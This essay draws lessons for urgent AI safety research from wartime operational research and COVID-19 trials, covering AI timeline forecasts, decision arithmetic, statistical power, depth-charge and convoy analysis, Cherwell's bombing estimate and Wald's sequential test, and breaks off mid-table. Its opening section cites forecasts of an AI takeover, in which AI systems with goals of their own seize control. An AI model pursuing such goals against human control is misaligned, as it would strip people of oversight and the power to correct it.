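# What emergency science in the Second World War and the COVID-19 pandemic teaches urgent AI safety research

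## Speed, error and deadlines in research

Emergency science is research that has to inform a decision before the usual cycle of study, review and replication can finish. Governments relied on it heavily in the Second World War, when scientists in Britain and the United States worked on submarine hunting, bombing and the inspection of munitions. They relied on it again during the COVID-19 pandemic, when doctors needed to know within weeks which drugs kept patients alive. Some of this quick work has held up well, but some was badly wrong, and officials acted on it before anyone noticed.

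Many researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, now think they are in a similar position. Much of their work concerns alignment, the technical problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. These researchers expect to need answers within a few years at most, and some now say within months.

### Why AI safety researchers see a deadline

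In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) describes a common view among people who work on AI safety. They expect that AI systems will soon do most of the work of building better AI systems, which will speed up progress and produce still better systems. They think this loop will lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. Williams thinks it is a mistake to dismiss this view. If it is right, alignment research that arrives after the loop has run may be useless.

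The best-known measurement behind this view comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. On METR's tasks, which are largely software, the horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold in a year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

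In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By takeover he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would be in charge, and that a person who wanted to stop them would have about as much chance as a private citizen against the US military. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) gives the definition at length. In an interview, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow, and the risk of takeover over that year at nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

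METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) moved many forecasts that month. Evaluators with unusual access examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a post by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

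Lifland and colleagues still changed their minds. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given such a speed-up less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. Now they all expect that at some point in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows things down, an AI company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They wrote that they were publishing quickly because of the urgency and that the modelling might contain errors, so the forecast is itself an example of emergency science. Three days later Jurkovic (2026), who also contributed to METR's time-horizon report, argued in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* that most nontechnical people in AI safety are following plans unlikely to pay off within 6 to 12 months, and that they should probably switch to plans that could.

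Forecasts differ a good deal, though. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations from METR's data with what OpenAI and Google have published about how AI performs on their own staff's work. For the same models, at an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated time horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compare AI to electricity and the internet, which were transformative but still ordinary technologies, and reject the view of AI as something like a separate species. Recent experience counts somewhat against the doubters. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that nearly everyone, including the forecasters with the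 best track records, had expected slower progress than occurred.

Much of this disagreement is about growth rates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's numbers to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size shifts the date at which horizons reach a given level by only about four months. Even Naam's factor of 33 would delay that date by only about a year and a half, if horizons on real work grew as fast as horizons on benchmarks. Naam's more important claim is that horizons on real work grow much more slowly and that the gap is widening. If that is so, researchers who cut corners to meet a 2027 deadline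 are sacrificing accuracy without any benefit.

### The harm of a late answer and the harm of a wrong one

Anyone who runs an urgent study has to weigh the harm of a late answer against the harm of a wrong one. Until the answer arrives, people have to make decisions without it, and in an epidemic some of them die while the study runs. A wrong answer can put a harmful drug into use or lead doctors to drop a good one. Which harm is greater depends heavily on whether the mistake is reversible.

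In a hypothetical case, doctors think a promising new drug has a 70 percent chance of working. It would save 20 lives a day if it works, but its side effects would kill 10 people a day if it doesn't. A trial would settle the question in 60 days, and the health ministry has to choose between handing out the drug now and waiting for the result.

Suppose first that the trial can go ahead while doctors use the drug, and that the ministry can withdraw the drug on the day the trial's results arrive. Acting now saves an expected 0.7 × 20 × 60 = 840 lives and loses an expected 0.3 × 10 × 60 = 180, so the ministry should act.

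Now suppose the ministry cannot reverse its decision. Patients demand the drug and nobody will join a trial that might deny it to them, so it stays in use for 600 days whether it helps or harms them. The expected gain from acting early is still 840 lives, because a drug that works would have come into use on day 60 anyway. The expected loss is now 0.3 × 10 × 600 = 1,800 lives. The ministry should wait, even though the drug and the evidence for it have not changed.

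In general, acting early pays when

$$p \, b \, T > (1-p) \, h \, L$$

where $p$ is the chance that the treatment works, $b$ its daily benefit if it does, $h$ its daily harm if it does not, $T$ the wait for a proper answer, and $L$ the time a mistake would last. With the numbers above, the break-even value of $L$ is 280 days. Anything that shortens $L$, such as a trial that keeps running or a withdrawal rule that everyone has agreed on beforehand, makes haste safer. Some mistakes have no such remedy: if a developer wrongly judges an AI system safe and a takeover of Christiano's kind follows, $L$ has no end.

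This arithmetic depends heavily on how well the early evidence supports the estimate of $p$. People in an emergency want treatments to work, and they tend to interpret early evidence too favorably. If the true chance was 30 percent, the ministry should have waited even in the reversible case, because the expected gain drops to 360 lives and the expected loss rises to 420.

### From experiment to accepted result

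In ordinary times, a finding goes through several steps before scientists rely on it. The team that did the work writes a paper and often posts it at once as a preprint, before outside experts have reviewed it for a journal. A journal editor then sends it to a few specialists for peer review. They look for faults in the method and reasoning, ask for changes, and advise whether to publish, which commonly takes months. Reviewers seldom see the raw data and hardly ever repeat the work, so peer review is better at catching a bad argument than a bad dataset. Replication is a harder test, in which other people repeat the study with new data to see whether they get the same result. That can take years, and many published findings fail it.

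In an emergency, people often make decisions around the time a preprint appears. In *The Uncertain Impact of Accelerating Science*, Mello and Magnus counted more than 54,000 journal articles on the new coronavirus in the pandemic's first year. They noted that results often reached the public before any expert had reviewed them, and that doctors and politicians promoted unproven cures based on those results. AI safety researchers also publish much of their work without journal review, often as posts on their own websites. Readers then depend on independent verification, a check by people who did not produce the result. This can take less time than a full replication. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, for example, needed only a computer and METR's existing data.

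### Bias, chance and the size of a study

Haste also affects which kind of study researchers run. An observational study compares people who happened to receive different treatments, whereas in a randomised trial the investigators assign treatments by chance.

The difference is easiest to see with a drug that does nothing. Imagine 1,000 patients, half of them mildly ill, with a 10 percent risk of death, and half severely ill, with a 40 percent risk. The drug is scarce, and doctors prefer not to use it on patients who look beyond help, so they treat 400 of the mild cases and 100 of the severe ones. Of the 500 treated patients, 80 (16 percent) die, compared with 170 (34 percent) of the 500 untreated patients, so the useless drug appears to cut deaths by about half. If the doctors had tossed a coin for each patient, each group would have had about 250 mild and 250 severe cases, and about 25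 percent of each group would have died.

Researchers who recorded how ill each patient was can compare patients who were equally ill, so that difference no longer misleads them. They cannot do this for differences that nobody recorded, but assigning treatment by coin toss evens those out as well. Adding more patients does not remove the bias either. Mello and Magnus describe how the US government let doctors give convalescent plasma, the blood plasma of people who had recovered from COVID-19, to nearly 70,000 patients with no control group, when the early evidence would have justified a randomised trial. A sample that large almost eliminates the error due to chance but does not reduce the bias. The Food and Drug Administration nevertheless authorised plasma for emergency use in August 2020, when researchers still could not show that the plasma itself helped.

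Randomisation guards against bias, but one group may still get more of the hardier patients by chance. This can lead to a false positive, which is finding an effect that does not exist, or a false negative, which is failing to find one that does. (Tests for infection make the same two kinds of error, which matters in the Santa Clara case below.) By convention, medical researchers usually set their threshold for declaring an effect so that 5 percent of treatments with no effect will appear to have one.

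A study's statistical power is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. Suppose a drug lowers the death rate from 25 percent to 20 percent, which would save many lives in a pandemic. A trial with 100 patients in each group has about a 13 percent chance of detecting that effect. With 1,000 in each group, the chance is about 76 percent.

Low power also makes positive findings more likely to be wrong. Suppose researchers test 1,000 treatments, of which 100 work this well and 900 do nothing. At the usual threshold, small trials will pick out 13 of the good treatments and 45 of the useless ones, so more than three-quarters of the positive findings will be wrong. The larger trials will also pick out 45 useless treatments, but they will find 76 of the good ones. A rush of small, separate trials is therefore a poor way to use a limited supply of patients, unless someone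 combines the results.

### The nine cases

Nine cases follow, two from the war and seven from the pandemic. Four are mostly stories of fast work that succeeded: British scientists' analysis of the campaign against German submarines (their part in the bombing campaign is more disputed), American statisticians' work on how to stop a test early without being misled by the result, the RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments in British hospitals, and Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme. In three, speed came with error or overconfidence: the early expert statements on where the virus came from, an antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, and two papers, one of them on the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine, that used a database from a company called Surgisphere. The last two concern what supported everyone else's work: the trial protocols and data systems prepared before the pandemic,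 and the reviewers who tried to keep up with the flood of papers during it.

The nine cases include both successes and failures, because either alone would give a misleading picture of how speed affects research. Having both also allows some direct comparisons. Hydroxychloroquine, for instance, appears in one of the Surgisphere papers and in RECOVERY within a few weeks in the spring of 2020, so the drug and the urgency were the same but the methods were very different. In most of the cases, later evidence has also shown who was right. The origin of the virus is still disputed, so that case is used to examine whether the experts' confidence matched what they knew at the time. The nine cases can't be used to estimate a success rate, because they were chosen for their outcomes and leave out the many hurried studies that were neither triumphs nor scandals.

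## British operational research against submarines and in the bombing campaign

In 1941 German submarines, or U-boats, sank about 2.2 million tons of shipping, while Germany lost only 35 U-boats. Britain could not wait for new weapons, so a small number of civilian scientists tried to get better results from the aircraft and ships the armed forces already had. They called this operational research. *Methods of Operations Research*, an early American textbook by Morse and Kimball, defines it as a scientific way of giving decision-makers numbers about the operations they control.

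### Scientists in the operations room

In March 1941, Patrick Blackett, a physicist who had fought at the Battle of Jutland as a naval officer, became scientific adviser to the head of RAF Coastal Command, whose aircraft guarded convoys and hunted U-boats. He soon had a research section there. One recruit, quoted by HistoryNet, listed its members as three physicists, four mathematicians, two astronomers, and eight physiologists and biologists. The section never had more than about 25 people, according to the Air Ministry's *The Origins and Development of Operational Research in the Royal Air Force* (1963).

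Blackett (1941), in *Scientists at the Operational Level*, explained that scientists had to work at headquarters because the useful data were in signals, track charts and combat reports, which secrecy rules kept in the operations rooms. He hoped that numbers would help commanders avoid "running the war by gusts of emotion". In one of his examples, a technical department rates weapon A as 50 percent more efficient than weapon B, but in action A has two successes and B has four. Blackett asked whether this proved that B was better. It does not, because if crews used both equally often and A really was 50 percent better, B would still score at least four of the six successes about 18 percent of the time.

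The scientists had no power to give orders, but the head of the section could go straight to the commander-in-chief. Harold Larnder, who later ran the section, compared it to a court jester, who could say things to the king that nobody else could. Being close to the staff mattered. When the RAF briefly moved Fighter Command's research section away from headquarters in 1943, its work soon fell below standard, and the RAF moved it back. At a meeting with no scientist present, Coastal Command officers decided to develop a 600-pound bomb, which the Air Ministry considered almost certainly a mistake.

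### The depth-charge setting

Aircraft attacked U-boats with depth charges, which explode at a preset depth. A U-boat crew that saw an aircraft coming would dive, and on average the boat had been out of sight for 50 seconds when the aircraft arrived. According to *Blackett's War*, McCue's review of Stephen Budiansky's book of the same name, the RAF worked out how deep a U-boat could get in that time and set its charges to explode at 100 to 150 feet.

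E. J. Williams, a physicist in Blackett's section, analysed the attacks made up to August 1941. About 1 percent had definitely sunk the U-boat and another 2.5 percent had probably done so. Williams saw that attacks should not be planned around the average U-boat. After 50 seconds underwater it could have turned in any direction, so a charge set to the right depth would still usually explode in the wrong place. But in about 40 percent of attacks the U-boat was still visible, or had been out of sight for less than 15 seconds, so the aircrew knew where it was.

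Depth charges set to explode at 100 feet were too deep to destroy U-boats on or near the surface. A 250-pound charge was lethal only within about 15 to 20 feet, so at that setting it could destroy a hull between roughly 80 and 120 feet down, but a surfaced U-boat's hull reached down only about 15 feet. A charge exploding at 25 feet would cover depths from about 5 to 45 feet. Williams recommended shallow settings and tighter patterns of charges, aimed at these U-boats.

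The change to 25 feet took much longer to have an effect in Britain than popular accounts suggest, because the RAF had no firing mechanism that worked at that depth until July 1942, almost a year after the last of the attacks that Williams studied. HistoryNet, describing the American version of the story, says the lethality of air attacks rose fivefold "instantly" after the change.

The share of attacks on visible U-boats that killed them did rise, from 2 or 3 percent in 1941 to about 40 percent in 1944. The shallow setting can't account for all of this rise. In April 1942 the command also received charges filled with Torpex, a stronger explosive that the scientists had been pressing for. They had pointed out that the chance of catching a U-boat in the lethal zone grows with the cube of the zone's radius, so a 20 percent larger radius would give about 73 percent more kills.

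Even then, results at the end of 1942 were disappointing. The Air Staff wanted a bigger bomb, while the scientists wanted more small ones. Photographs of the attacks showed that the main problem was aim. The error along the line of flight was 50 to 60 yards, not the 20 or so that aircrew believed. On average, the charges fell about 60 yards ahead of the conning tower, because crews had learned to allow for the U-boat's forward movement and were allowing far too much. The scientists also used the measured errors to calculate that widening the spacing between charges from 36 to 100 feet would raise the kill rate from 19 to 26 percent of attacks. Coastal Command accepted the change in March 1943.

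### The size of a convoy

Blackett moved to the Admiralty, which ran the navy, around the end of 1941. His group was studying how well escorts protected convoys when it noticed that the number of ships lost hardly depended on the convoy's size. If so, each ship was safer in a large convoy, which contradicted naval doctrine.

US Navy analysts found the same pattern in 114 transatlantic convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943. The first three columns below come from their study, as reproduced in *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping* on ibiblio. The last column gives a rough loss rate for a convoy in the middle of each size range.

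| Merchant ships in convoy | Average escorts | Average ships sunk per convoy | Approximate loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.6% |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, the British researchers broke the danger to a ship into three steps. A U-boat first had to find the convoy, and large convoys were almost as hard to find as small ones. It then had to get past the escorts, and its chance of doing so depended on the number of escorts per mile of perimeter. Once inside, it sank about the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size, because even a small convoy had more ships than it could attack.

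The perimeter is where large convoys gain most. If ships keep the same distance from one another, the area of a convoy grows in proportion to the number of ships, $N$, but its perimeter grows only with $\sqrt{N}$. The number of escorts needed to keep the same protection per mile is therefore

$$E(N) = E_0 \sqrt{\frac{N}{N_0}}$$

where $E_0$ is the number that protects a convoy of $N_0$ ships. In January 1943 the average North Atlantic convoy had 33 ships and 6.9 escorts, according to ibiblio's *Convoys*. At that standard, a convoy of 40 ships needs 6.9 × √(40/33) = 7.6 escorts, or 8 in practice, and a convoy of 80 needs 10.7, or 11. Two separate convoys of 40 would need 16 escorts between them. If each convoy loses one ship whatever its size, they would also lose two ships out of 80 instead of one.

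This was an observational study, and the losses were very uneven. In January 1943, ten of the fourteen North Atlantic convoys lost one ship between them and the other four lost 14, so any average depended heavily on a few convoys. The US analysts conceded that their data included too few losses for unquestionable statistical significance. But the three size groups in the table had almost the same number of escorts, so escort numbers, the most obvious alternative explanation, cannot account for the result. The geometry also gives a reason to expect it, though McCue notes that this argument came later. Blackett had only the statistics when he made up his mind, and he tested his confidence by asking which size of convoy he would choose if his own children had to cross the Atlantic.

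Large convoys also caused delays, because ships had to wait for one another and then crowded the ports. The US analysts gave the example of a ship that spends 10 days at sea and 15 in port on each trip. They wrote that it would carry 20 percent less cargo if larger convoys raised its time in port to 20 days. The correct figure is about 17 percent, because each trip would take 30 days instead of 25. That loss would still outweigh the ships saved unless U-boats were sinking a great many.

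### The estimate behind the bombing of German housing

Scientists also advised on the bombing of Germany. The physicist Lord Cherwell (Frederick Lindemann), who headed Winston Churchill's statistical office, made a very influential calculation that turned out to be badly wrong.

Cherwell knew how inaccurate British bombing was. In 1941 his assistant D. M. Butt had examined photographs from night raids made that June and July. About a third of aircraft came back without claiming to have attacked their main target. Of the crews that did, only a third had come within five miles of the aiming point, and over the industrial Ruhr only a tenth, according to Weapons and Warfare. So about two of every nine aircraft that set out got within five miles.

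If bombers could not find factories, they could perhaps still hit whole cities. Cherwell (1942), in *Estimation of bombing effect*, offered a simple method of working out what this would achieve. Raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns suggested that a ton of bombs on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. A bomber would fly about 14 missions before it was lost and carry about 3 tons each time, so it would drop about 40 tons in all. British factories expected to deliver 10,000 bombers by the middle of 1943. If half of their bombs fell on built-up areas, the result would be

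$$10{,}000 \times 40 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times (100 \text{ to } 200) = 20 \text{ to } 40 \text{ million people}$$

About 22 million Germans, a third of the population, lived in the 58 largest towns. Cherwell concluded that bombing could drive most of them from their homes and that this would break the spirit of the people.

Henry Tizard, the chemist who had led the committee behind Britain's radar defences, objected to the inputs. He expected about 7,000 bombers, not 10,000, and thought that only a quarter of the bombs would land where they were meant to. Those two changes alone reduce the useful tonnage from 200,000 to 70,000, and Tizard's own total was no more than 50,000. Blackett thought the original estimate was about six times too high. He later recalled that the main mistake was to assume that every bomber delivered in the period would drop its lifetime's load by the end of it, which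 was impossible for a bomber delivered in the last week.

The claim that losing homes would break people's morale was no better supported. Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal surveyed the effects of the raids on Birmingham and Hull and found no breakdown of morale in either city.

Cherwell's estimate prevailed partly because the policy already existed. Bomber Command had received a new directive in February 1942, and on the night of 28 March, two days before Cherwell wrote to Churchill, it sent 234 aircraft against the old timbered city of Lübeck. According to the Canadian official history, Churchill had said on 13 March that bombing was "better than doing nothing" but would not be decisive. Cherwell then gave him a short calculation with a hopeful answer, which Churchill was poorly equipped to challenge. The Past's *Churchill and the scientists* recounts that he twice failed the entrance examination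 for the army's officer school because of his mathematics.

Others did look at Cherwell's figures. In a minute to Churchill of 6 April 1942, Archibald Sinclair, the air minister, found them "simple, clear and convincing", provided that bomber production could reach the necessary scale. In a minute of 2 April 1942 to Norman Bottomley, a fellow RAF officer, Baker compared Cherwell's tonnage with a separate estimate, found little difference, and agreed that 250,000 tons would do decisive damage. But Baker was checking how many bombs Germany could withstand, while Tizard and Blackett were disputing how many Britain could drop, and by when.

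In their letters of April 1942, Tizard and Cherwell disagreed more about the numbers than about what to do about them. Tizard wrote to Cherwell on 20 April only that the policy could not be decisive before mid-1943. In a letter to Sinclair the same day, he did not disagree with the policy but thought it needed a much larger force. Cherwell replied to Tizard on 22 April that even Tizard's low figures would mean catastrophe for Germany. The dispute later became a legend, told most famously by the novelist and civil servant C. P. Snow, in which good arithmetic lost to political influence. The letters do not support Snow's claim, quoted in Wilkie's *Massacre by miscalculation*, that everyone agreed the offensive was not worth concentrating on if Tizard and Blackett were right.

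According to Snow, post-war surveys showed that Cherwell's estimate was ten times too high, a larger error than even his critics had claimed. The US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that bombing made about 7.5 million Germans homeless. That is roughly a third of the number Cherwell had expected, even though it includes almost two years of much heavier raids after the period his forecast covered. German arms production kept rising until the middle of 1944.

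### How much the feedback mattered

Some of the work by Coastal Command's scientists supports the usual lesson that they got things right because the next few weeks of operations would show whether they were wrong. Radar specialists had calculated that the range at which an aircraft's radar could detect U-boats would grow with the square root of the aircraft's height, so the Air Staff wanted crews to fly high, but some squadrons disagreed. When the scientists analysed actual contacts, they found little or no gain above 2,000 feet with the radar then in use, because echoes from the waves also spread as the aircraft climbed. The photographs of depth-charge attacks also showed that crews were wrong about their aim. The scientists were themselves wrong about low-level bombsights. They had promoted one that failed, and in 1941 they were pessimistic about the one that eventually worked.

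Quick feedback played a smaller part in the two famous analyses. Williams drew on records from the first two years of the war, and the new firing mechanism took months to arrive. With convoys, the feedback was almost useless. Blackett's group reached its conclusion early in 1943, and in May the U-boats withdrew from the North Atlantic. By then there were also more escorts and more long-range aircraft, with better radar, so the fall in losses is weak evidence about the effect of convoy size. The finding rests instead on the earlier records and the geometry. In both cases, though, the scientists had written records of many similar attacks and their outcomes.

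Bomber Command had plenty of data as well. Its research section received a report on every returning aircraft and studied photographs of where the bombs fell. But nobody in England could observe the effect Cherwell had predicted on German morale and on the war. Researchers in AI safety often have the same difficulty. Freeman Dyson, a physicist who worked in the section as a young man, told Web of Stories that he and his colleagues understood by about March 1944 that the attempt to burn Berlin had failed. They could not change the policy, and he spent his time trying to save the lives of bomber crews. In the same interview, he said that the command's secrecy served mostly to keep out people like Blackett. The Air Ministry gives a more favourable account, in which the commander, Arthur Harris, relied heavily on his scientists' advice, though its examples mostly concern how to bomb and how to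 lose fewer aircraft.

Mistakes at Coastal Command were also easier to undo. The navy could return to smaller convoys with the next sailing, whereas a bomber programme committed factories and trained crews for years. The bomber programme also took long-range aircraft needed in the Atlantic. In late 1942, convoys in contact with U-boats lost 75 ships in 43 days without air cover and 24 ships in 38 days with it. At the rate without air cover, they would have lost about 66 ships in those 38 days. Using such figures and counting the ships saved when aircraft sank U-boats, the scientists estimated that one long-range aircraft saved an average of 16 ships in its lifetime.

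### How much credit the scientists deserve

Much of the story comes from the people involved. C. H. Waddington, a biologist who led the Coastal Command section late in the war, wrote its history in 1946, and the Air Ministry's account relied mainly on what the research sections had written about themselves. Even so, the Air Ministry's account does not give the scientists sole credit. An RAF paper of December 1939 had already pointed out that many U-boats were near the surface when attacked and that attacks on long-submerged ones would achieve little, and the Air Staff knew this too. Williams added a measurement of how much this mattered and a clear explanation of why the settings were wrong.

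Commanders could be inconsistent about the scientists' value. John Slessor, who led Coastal Command in 1943, wrote in a foreword to Waddington's book that the scientists deserved much of the credit for defeating the U-boats that year, according to Weapons and Warfare. But in his autobiography he mocked the idea that anyone could forecast a battle "by doing sums".

Slessor had in mind the Bay of Biscay, which U-boats crossed on their way to the Atlantic. Williams and Blackett had argued for sending more bombers there, and McCue judges their predictions more right than wrong. From May to early August 1943, aircraft in the area sank 28 U-boats and damaged 22. The U-boats then went back to crossing underwater by day, and only three were lost in 162 crossings over the next three months. Waters (2023), a naval officer and historian who helped write the Admiralty's account of the campaign, argues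 in *Some Reflections upon the Battle of the Atlantic, 1939-1945* that hunting U-boats this way was a poor use of aircraft. Waters found that aircraft escorting convoys sank more U-boats per hour flown than aircraft sent to hunt them.

Waters is also unimpressed by the discovery that large convoys were safer. English and Dutch commanders of the seventeenth century knew this, he says, and used large convoys whenever they could. The navy of 1942 had forgotten it, so somebody had to prove it again. In the records of 1918, he found that ships in Mediterranean convoys, which averaged 7.5 ships, had been lost at exactly twice the rate of ships in Atlantic convoys, which averaged 15. Those records were in the basement of the building where Blackett's group worked, and Waters thinks they would have given the group the answer in a few hours, early in 1942 instead of 1943.

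## The Statistical Research Group and tests that stop early

While Coastal Command's scientists studied records of past attacks by aircrew, a group of statisticians at Columbia University studied how many shells a navy must test-fire to learn whether a new design is better than the old one. Each round used ammunition and time. The group's best-known answer was the sequential test, in which testers check results as they arrive and stop as soon as the evidence crosses a limit set in advance. It often needs only about half as many rounds as a fixed-length test with the same risk of error.

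### The group and its work

The Statistical Research Group existed from 1942 to 1945. *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America* traces it to Warren Weaver, a mathematician who ran wartime research on aiming guns and wanted Americans to develop a British mathematical theory of air combat. In the summer of 1942, Weaver asked Harold Hotelling, a statistician at Columbia, to help him recruit a team. Hotelling recommended two former students, W. Allen Wallis and Jacob Wolfowitz. Wallis was teaching at Stanford and became the group's director of research. O'Reilly's *The Statistical Research Group of World War II* suggests that he may never have finished his PhD because he was called to New York.

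In a 1980 memoir, which the blog Conversable Economist quotes at length, Wallis called the group "the most extraordinary group of statisticians ever organized". Besides Hotelling and Wolfowitz, it included the statistician Leonard Savage, the mathematician Abraham Wald, and the economists Milton Friedman and George Stigler, who both later won Nobel Prizes. About 30 young women, mostly mathematics graduates of Hunter and Vassar colleges, did the computing.

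The armed forces supplied the problems, and Weaver's civilian Applied Mathematics Panel picked the ones where mathematics could make a practical difference. The Statistical Research Group carried out hundreds of analyses on subjects such as the mix of ammunition in aircraft guns, the inspection of rocket fuel and the settings of artillery fuzes.

One of the first studies was about whether a fighter attacking a bomber from behind should carry eight .50-calibre machine guns or four 20 mm cannon. The statisticians asked experienced officers for ranges that would almost certainly contain the true values, then worked out whether the remaining uncertainty affected the choice. It did, because the machine guns were better under four of five assumptions about how easily the aircraft could be shot down, but the cannon had a 20 percent advantage under the fifth. Weaver called the study "necessarily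 inconclusive", but it showed the officers what they needed to measure.

The group was further from the fighting than Blackett's section. Casselman writes in *The Legend of Abraham Wald* that it generally answered the question it was asked and let the military decide what to do.

### A captain's complaint

QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* quotes a memoir in which Friedman described the problem that led to sequential analysis. In the problem, the Navy has two projectile designs, A and B, and fires them in pairs, recording which does better each time. The standard method was to fix the number of firings in advance, say 1,000. The Navy would prefer A if A won more than 53 percent of them, prefer B if A won fewer than 47 percent, and otherwise conclude that there was no clear difference.

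Captain Garret L. Schuyler, of the Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, told Wallis that this was wasteful. An experienced ordnance officer watching the test would often see within a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred, that the new design was worse or much better than anyone had hoped. Schuyler wanted a rule, written down beforehand, for when to stop. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) gives the same complaint but describes the test as one of anti-aircraft fire against a dive bomber. Factory inspectors were already cutting tests short when a batch looked very good or very bad, and the Navy wanted to know whether this was justified.

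In 1943, Wallis and Friedman realised that a test designed to stop early might be less efficient than the standard one if it ran to the end, but could more than make up for that by usually ending sooner. Friedman was fairly confident that they could work out the theory themselves, but Wallis doubted it. Friedman said the idea might well be bigger than any either of them would have again. They knew they could not expect much credit if they gave it away, but they decided to take it to Wald, a much stronger mathematician.

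Wald had come to the United States in 1938, the year Germany annexed Austria, after losing his academic position in Vienna because he was Jewish. Wallis and Friedman had to get permission to see him, because his time was considered "too valuable to be wasted". He was unenthusiastic at first. The next day he phoned to say that the idea made sense, but that he expected any such test to be less powerful than existing ones. The day after that, he phoned again to say that such tests existed, that they were more powerful, and that he could explain how to make them.

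### How Wald's test works

Suppose an inspector has to accept or reject a large batch of fuzes. In a good batch 5 percent are defective, and in a bad one 15 percent are. The inspector draws fuzes at random, one at a time, and after each one calculates how much more probable the results so far would be if the batch were bad than if it were good. Statisticians call this number the likelihood ratio. After $n$ fuzes, of which $x$ are defective, it is

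$$L_n = \left(\frac{0.15}{0.05}\right)^{x}\left(\frac{0.85}{0.95}\right)^{n-x}$$

Taking logarithms turns this into a running total that starts at zero. Each defective fuze adds ln(0.15/0.05) = 1.10, and each sound one subtracts 0.11. The inspector rejects the batch if the total reaches an upper limit, accepts it if the total falls to a lower limit, and otherwise tests another fuze. Wald called this the sequential probability ratio test.

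The limits depend on how much error the inspector will tolerate. Let $\alpha$ be the chance of rejecting a good batch and $\beta$ the chance of accepting a bad one. Suppose the inspector rejects when the likelihood ratio reaches some number $B$. Then every sequence of results that ends in rejection is at least $B$ times as probable with a bad batch as with a good one. Adding up all those sequences shows that the chance of rejecting a bad batch, $1-\beta$, is at least $B$ times the chance of rejecting a good one, so $\alpha \le (1-\beta)/B$. If the inspector accepts when the ratio falls to $A$, the same argument gives $\beta \le A(1-\alpha)$. Wald treated both as equalities, which gives the limits for the running total:

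$$\ln B = \ln\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad \ln A = \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

With both error rates at 5 percent, the limits are ln 19 and ln(1/19), or about +2.94 and −2.94. The inspector can reject the batch if the first three fuzes are defective, or accept it if the first 27 are sound. Each defective fuze adds about ten to the number of sound ones needed to accept the batch.

The error rates are approximate because the total usually jumps a little past a limit instead of landing on it. Without this overshoot, they would be exact (Lai, 2009, *Martingales in Sequential Analysis and Time Series, 1945–1985*). In the example, the total can pass the lower limit by at most 0.11, so the chance of accepting a bad batch is very close to 5 percent. It can pass the upper limit by as much as 1.10, so the true chance of rejecting a good batch could be anywhere from about 1.7 to 5 percent. The test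 is therefore slightly stricter than it needs to be.

Wald also found a simple way to estimate how many fuzes the test needs on average. With a good batch, the average change in the total per fuze is 0.05 × 1.10 − 0.95 × 0.11, or about −0.051. The test ends near −2.94 about 95 percent of the time and near +2.94 the other 5 percent, so the average final total is about −2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.051 gives about 52 fuzes. With a bad batch, the total rises by about 0.070 per fuze, and the test needs about 38 fuzes. Overshoot adds a few more in each case. A fixed-size test with the same error rates needs about 90.

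Real batches can also have defect rates between the good and bad ones. The test takes longest on average when the rate is about 9 percent, where the total doesn't tend to move either way, but even then it needs only about 71 fuzes on average. Armitage, in *Sequential Analysis*, found it remarkable that in many practical situations this worst average is still below the size of the fixed test. Individual tests can run much longer, so Wald suggested stopping after some large number of observations and making the best decision available. In 1948 he and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same two error rates needs fewer observations on average, whether the batch is good or bad.

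### The trouble with unplanned looks

Schuyler's experienced officer would have saved many rounds, but would also have made more mistakes than a fixed test. Suppose two projectile designs are equally good. With 1,000 paired firings and a single check at the end, the Navy can choose its threshold so that it wrongly declares a winner only 5 percent of the time. If it checks after every 100 firings and stops the first time the result passes that same threshold, it will wrongly declare a winner about 19 percent of the time. Each check is another chance to stop during a lucky run by one of the designs. If the Navy could keep firing and checking without limit, it would be certain to declare a false winner eventually.

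In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock published a remedy for tests that examine results in batches. Researchers fix the number of looks in advance and use the same stricter threshold at every look. His table of thresholds assumes that the batches are the same size and that the two options are in fact equally good.

| Looks at the data | False positives with a 5% threshold at every look | Threshold per look that keeps the total at 5% |
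|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
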